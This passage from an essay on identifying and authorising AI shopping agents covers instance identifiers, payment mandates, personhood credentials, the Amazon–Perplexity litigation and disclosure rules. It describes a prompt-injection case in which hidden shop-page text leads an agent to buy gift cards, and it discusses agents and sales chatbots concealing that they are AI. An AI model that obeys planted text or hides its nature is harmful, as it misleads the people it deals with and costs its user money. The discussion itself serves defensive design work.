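When something goes wrong, an investigator also needs to know which running copy of the agent did it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. It compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance history. Each instance needs its own identifier because two instances of the same model can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The identifier could lead to safety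 certificates, earlier incidents and the company running the system. If an agent creates a helper, the helper's identifier could point back to the instance that created it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that an OAuth token can't link a helper to its creator, or connect what one agent does at different shops.

An identifier is of little use if a fraudster can attach it to his own agent. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed that the company sign the identifier and bind it to the agent's output with a standard such as C2PA, which underlies Content Credentials. They recommended only limited experiments, starting with areas such as financial transactions and contact with real people. Researchers still disagree on the basic design. Some prefer identifiers issued by a company or an identity provider, while *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that cryptography makes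 unique without a central provider.

### Authorising the payment

Payment schemes come closest to recording that Ana agreed to one particular purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three from industry. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the customer's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to a hash of the transaction, so the mandate no longer matches if the price or product changes. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises how agents check out. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants confirm which agent they are dealing with. Visa's scheme helps most with the first question in the table, and Google's with the third.

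Even an authentic mandate can fail if somebody uses it twice. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues, who proposed changes to Google's protocol that would make each mandate work only once.

Spending limits can also fail when several agents act at the same time. Say Ana allows her agents $150 a day, and two of them try to spend $100 each at the same moment. If both check the limit before either records its purchase, both purchases go through and Ana has spent $200. *Provable Authority* proposes setting the money aside before issuing a single-use permission, so one of the purchases would fail. It also proposes checking an agent's authority against the same up-to-date record a company keeps for its human staff, which should help when an employee who set up a purchasing agent leaves.

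### Proving there is a person without giving a name

Some businesses need to know only that an agent represents one distinct person, not who that person is. A concert promoter who allows four tickets per fan, for example, wants to stop one dealer from posing as a thousand fans. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that let people prove to a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer such as a government would give each person only one credential, and the person would have a different pseudonym on each site so that sites could not link their records of the same person.

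South and colleagues propose combining these credentials with delegation, so that an online space meant for humans could admit an agent if a verified person had authorized it. The dealer could still rent other people's credentials, but would have to pay for them. An anonymous credential is much less useful in a dispute over ten pairs of shoes, because the shop needs somebody it can bill.

### Amazon against Perplexity

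Merchants have made the most forceful demands for agents to identify themselves. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon claimed that Perplexity committed computer fraud by hiding that Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity replied that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon may also have been concerned about its advertising business, since an agent doesn't look at targeted ads.

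According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a federal judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems on 9 March 2026 after finding "strong evidence" that the company had broken hacking laws, but the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered the case. The Ninth Circuit threw the order out on 4 August.

The decision depended on how the Comet browser works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains. Comet runs on the user's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

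That makes the shopper responsible for the visit under hacking law, but it doesn't settle who pays for a bad purchase. The judges said they had not decided whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims, which are civil suits over harm (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon may still set terms for its customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments added to McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. He also thinks a company that does more of the work for its users might cross an undefined line and become the responsible party. An agent that browses from its maker's own servers would be an obvious test.

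On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to its terms of service. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The evening before, it had begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026).

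Amazon compares these agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should work openly with restaurants and respect a restaurant's refusal. It is asking agents to identify themselves and to leave when told to, and the second demand makes them less willing to meet the first. Companies adopted email authentication because it got their mail into Gmail inboxes, whereas an agent that identifies itself to Amazon may lose its access. As with writers who hide AI help, an agent has reason to stay quiet if disclosure would mean losing everything it came for, since being caught can hardly be worse. Agents are more likely to sign their requests at shops that offer something in return, such as guaranteed access or faster service.

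### The person who answers the phone

At its developer conference in May 2018, Google played recordings of Duplex, an AI assistant that booked a haircut and called a restaurant in a realistic voice, with pauses and an "mm-hmm". The people who answered did not seem to realise they were talking to software. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google promised Duplex would identify itself.

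Those critics were mostly journalists and researchers, so the episode doesn't show how much the people taking such calls cared. A salon may care more about whether the customer will turn up, which it can't tell from learning that the caller is a machine.

We have better evidence about people who receive sales calls. In an experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues had either chatbots or human staff call more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as skilled employees. When chatbots disclosed at the start that they were chatbots, purchases fell by about 80%. The customers clearly minded, which gives sellers a strong reason not to disclose. But people may mind less when a machine is buying from them rather than selling to them. Most of Pew's respondents, after all, did not mind if a helpful customer service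 chat turned out to be AI.

Besides its rules on media, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, an exception that again resembles Wheeler and Gleason's test. It would cover an agent that telephones a shop but not one that fills in the shop's order form with no human on the other side. Even when the duty applies, as Chan and colleagues point out, the person who answers the phone may still not know which system is calling. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests adding identifiers to the existing duty, which would at least give that person an identifier to report.

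### Where email and ghostwriting stop being useful guides

Judging by email, intermediaries should do the checking, so that Ana doesn't need to know what a signed request is, just as she doesn't need to know about DMARC. A card network or a large web host could check signatures for thousands of small shops. This works well against impostors but badly when an attacker takes over a genuine agent.

Suppose a shop's page contains hidden text telling any visiting agent to buy gift cards, and Ana's agent obeys. The agent's signature is valid and Ana's delegation token is real, just as mail from a hijacked employee account passes every sender check. A mandate for one pair of shoes at up to $120 would block the gift cards, provided that software outside the model enforces it. It would not stop hidden text from steering the agent to the attacker's own bad shoes at $119. The mandate caps the loss,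 but it doesn't show whether someone manipulated the agent.

Ghostwriting suggests that people will accept an agent's act if the principal supplied the aim, approved the result and answers for it. Ana fits that description well if she sees the shoes and the price before pressing a button to buy them. She fits it less well if she has told the agent to replace her shoes whenever they wear out, because she never sees each order. Biden's largest clemency grants raised the same problem. In such cases, a record of the principal's instructions, which a delegation token can provide, matters more than a record of the signature.

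Asking Ana to approve everything doesn't solve the problem. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get constant requests start approving them without looking. The rule for when checking is worthwhile suggests that they would often be right to do so. Suppose one order in 1,000 is wrong, a mistake costs Ana the full price, and careful checking catches 90% of mistakes. At Herley's hourly rate, checking a $120 order is worth about 27 seconds of her time, and checking a $5 order about one second. An agent could reasonably ask before a large purchase and rely on fixed limits for small ones.

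Making Ana answer for a hijacked agent is also less fair than making a president answer for a speech. The president can read the speech before giving it, but Ana can't see the hidden text that misled her agent. American law caps a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but a purchase is harder to call unauthorised when the cardholder gave the agent the card. There is a good case for holding the agent's maker liable, because it can fix a weakness for all its customers at once, while Ana can only watch her own orders. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could help a court divide the blame by helping to show that a third party had hijacked one particular instance of an agent.

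### Surveillance, small developers and gatekeepers

If agents signed every request, websites could build a history of what each agent does. Meunier and Major accept that their protocol reduces anonymity, and advise tying a key to a company or role, never to an individual person. If one company's key covers a million users, a shop learns little about any one of them from the signature. But someone who runs a personal agent with its own key could be easy to track.

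*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative in which an outside body, called an anchor, vets an agent's operator and issues a credential. Websites then learn that one of the anchor's approved agents is visiting, but not which one, and can't use the credential to link its visits. They can still limit how many requests each agent makes, but they can't block one misbehaving agent or audit what it did. The draft has not yet had much security analysis. For shopping, it would be sensible for agents to browse anonymously and say whom they are acting for only at the checkout, where the shop needs a name and address anyway.

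Small developers face a different risk, which is that websites may shut their agents out. In principle Web Bot Auth helps them, since they need only a key and a web address, with no prior arrangement with each site, while a dedicated block of internet addresses is expensive. But a shop may find it easiest to admit a few famous names and turn everyone else away, and an anchor could charge $100 or accept only registered companies. Under its charter, the IETF group is supposed to avoid creating bottlenecks, but it can't decide whom a shop lets in. Chan and colleagues would still give agents without identifiers access but slow down their financial transactions. Meunier and Major also stress that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, which is sensible while most requests are unsigned.

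The objection about gatekeepers is harder to answer, because Amazon has its own shopping assistants and a reason to keep rivals out. The EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, backed Perplexity in the appeal. The court thought banning the agent "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon's reply, that a business may choose its intermediaries, is reasonable for a restaurant that can't cope with more delivery orders. It is weaker for the world's largest online marketplace, because customers can't easily shop elsewhere without giving something up. Goldman sees problems either way. If the law enforces every website's rules, people may break some they never knew about, but websites also need some power to turn away hostile visitors.

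Anonymous credentials would prevent some of this discrimination, because a shop couldn't single out one company's agent among those the same anchor had approved. The shop could still reject every agent approved by that anchor, or reject agents altogether. A technical standard can help a shop recognise Ana's agent, but only competition or the law can make the shop serve it.
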